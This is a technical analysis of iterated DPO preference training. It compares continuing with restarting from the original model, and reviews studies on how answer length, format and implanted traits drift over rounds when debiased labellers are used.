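$$\pi_k \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_{k-1}}{\pi_0}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

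Write $u_k = \log(\pi_k/\pi_0)$ for how far the policy has moved from the original on a given answer. The reference policy is $\pi_{k-1}$ when training continues and $\pi_0$ when it restarts. Leaving out constants that are the same for every answer, this gives

$$\text{continuing:}\quad u_k = \Big(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\Big)u_{k-1} \qquad\qquad \text{restarting:}\quad u_k = \frac{1}{\beta}\,u_{k-1}$$

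At $\beta = 0.1$, one of the values used in the experiment, the difference from the original model would grow 11-fold per round when continuing and 10-fold when restarting. Restarting would then offer almost no protection, contrary to what Roe and colleagues observed.

The likely reason is that training stopped well short of the minimum. After the seed round, each model trained for a single pass over 40 to 160 pairs with a small learning rate, which can change a model only slightly. These changes add up when each round continues from the previous round's model, but not when each round restarts from the same model. The one restarted setup in which a trait grew fits this explanation. It used a constant learning rate and a large batch of pairs, and the score rose slightly, then stopped rising after the second round.

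So restarting may protect a policy only when each round of training is light. Neither study tested restarted DPO with the tens of thousands of pairs that developers often use. Restarting worked for Wolf and colleagues even though they trained heavily in each round, but they also had accurate new labels every time.

### From implanted traits to answer length

The DPO labels in this experiment favoured whatever distinguished the newest model from the original. If the newest model wrote longer answers, the labels would favour length too, and more consistently as the gap widened. A length-debiased labeller is meant to avoid that. Growth in length under these labels shows that continuing from one round to the next builds up a preference present in every round's data, as in the ten-round example, but not whether length would grow under neutral labels.

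The choice of original model also matters. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* describes a 2007 result on chains of learners, each taught by the last. In the long run, their output depends on each new learner's starting state and no longer on what the first one was taught. Roe and colleagues implanted the traits they studied, so restarting mostly meant returning to a model that showed less of them. An ordinary chat model may already be wordy, and restarting from it would bring that wordiness back each round.

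*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also models repeated training as a chain of learners. According to Roe and colleagues, the paper proves that a model's initial biases grow in such a chain, and supports this with a DPO experiment on length bias in which the model trained on its own answers. Implanted traits, by contrast, mostly held steady or faded. The two results may be compatible, because the model that each restarted round begins with lacks the implanted trait but could already have a habit of writing long answers.

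The DPO runs also changed the style of answers in ways nobody had selected for. In a bliss run, the average number of characters per sentence had fallen sharply by the fourth round, and answers became strings of short, repetitive reassurances. The coherence score from GPT-4o-mini fell only a little, so a team watching only the trait and the coherence score could have missed the change. Shorter sentences don't necessarily mean shorter answers, however, since an answer can contain any number of them.

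### The search for a debiased labeller over several rounds

A literature search found no experiment in which a length-debiased reward model or judge labelled data for several successive rounds while the researchers tracked both answer length and other traits, though a few come close.

Tests of debiased reward models usually involve training a policy only once. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, for example, uses a corrected reward model to label data for DPO and compares sample answers from before and after training. After training on the ordinary reward model's labels, the answers were longer and had more bold text and paragraph breaks. After training on the corrected labels, Gemma 2's sample answer went from five paragraphs to six, and Llama 3's kept the same number. These are the right features to track, but the paper gives only a handful of examples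 from one round.

Format can drift over rounds in the same way as length. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) compared repeated DPO with a single offline run, allowing both the same number of queries to an uncorrected reward model. After one round on 20,000 pairs, the policy's format bias was about as strong as that of the offline policy trained on 60,000, and later rounds strengthened it. The paper's explanation is that a policy that keeps generating new answers finds the reward model's biases more efficiently. Format could still drift this way if the labeller's length preference were removed.

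DICE, Chen, Liu and colleagues' method for labeling answers with the policy's own implicit reward, comes closest to a multi-round test because it refits its length penalty to every new batch. But each round's training data also include pairs from UltraFeedback, whose chosen and rejected answers are already similar in length. These pairs give the policy a steady supply of outside labels, somewhat like the gold labels in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, so the results can't separate the effect of the length correction from the effect of the pairs.

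Kim, Yoon and colleagues ran the closest test with a fixed reward model, the four rounds in which they subtracted a length penalty from PairRM's scores. Their appendix shows how little the first round revealed:

| Penalty per unit of length | Mean length after round one | After round four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,418 | 1,709 |
| 0.0001 | 1,414 | – |
| 0.001 | 1,406 | 1,689 |
| 0.01 | 1,433 | – |

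The initial policy's answers averaged 1,409 characters. A length penalty of 0.001 seemed to stop the growth in round one, so the team kept it for the remaining rounds. Over those rounds, answers grew by 283 characters with the penalty and 291 without it. The differences in round one were probably noise, since the strongest penalty produced the longest answers. A correction that looks successful after one round can therefore have almost no effect by the fourth.

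This run doesn't show that a debiased labeller fails, because the team did not report whether the penalty had removed PairRM's length preference. They measured other traits under ordinary repeated DPO. GPT-4o identified the most prominent features of each policy's answers, such as vividness or depth, and the distribution of these features moved steadily away from the initial policy's. The policy's implicit reward also became worse at picking the more honest or harmless of two answers. The team did not publish these measurements for the run with the length penalty, so we don't know whether the penalty slowed these changes or made them worse.

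The paper's own method, which assigns preferred features to each prompt, controlled length even when the features were random (1,211 characters after four rounds, compared with 1,187 for the full method). So matching the proportions in human data wasn't needed to control length, although it raised the length-controlled win rate from 11.6% to 15.2%.

There is also direct evidence that training on length-neutral labels can change the length of a model's answers. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) used judge models' labels and DPO to make a model's writing more colloquial. The judges favoured shorter answers, and training shortened the model's answers. Balancing length across the dataset did not prevent this. The team then kept only 90 pairs in which the two answers were within 30 characters of each other. The median answer length still fell from 237 characters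 to 121 according to the results table, or 170 according to the text.

The paper's explanation is that colloquial writing tends to be brief. Length barely distinguished the two responses in any training pair, but the policy learned a style that goes with short answers. A labeller that rewards thoroughness or caution could make answers longer in the same way. The experiment was small, and its successive versions were revisions of the data or the training recipe, so it doesn't show how the effect would build up. But if a labeller kept rewarding such a style and each round continued from the last policy, length would move further every round, even without any length bias in the labels.
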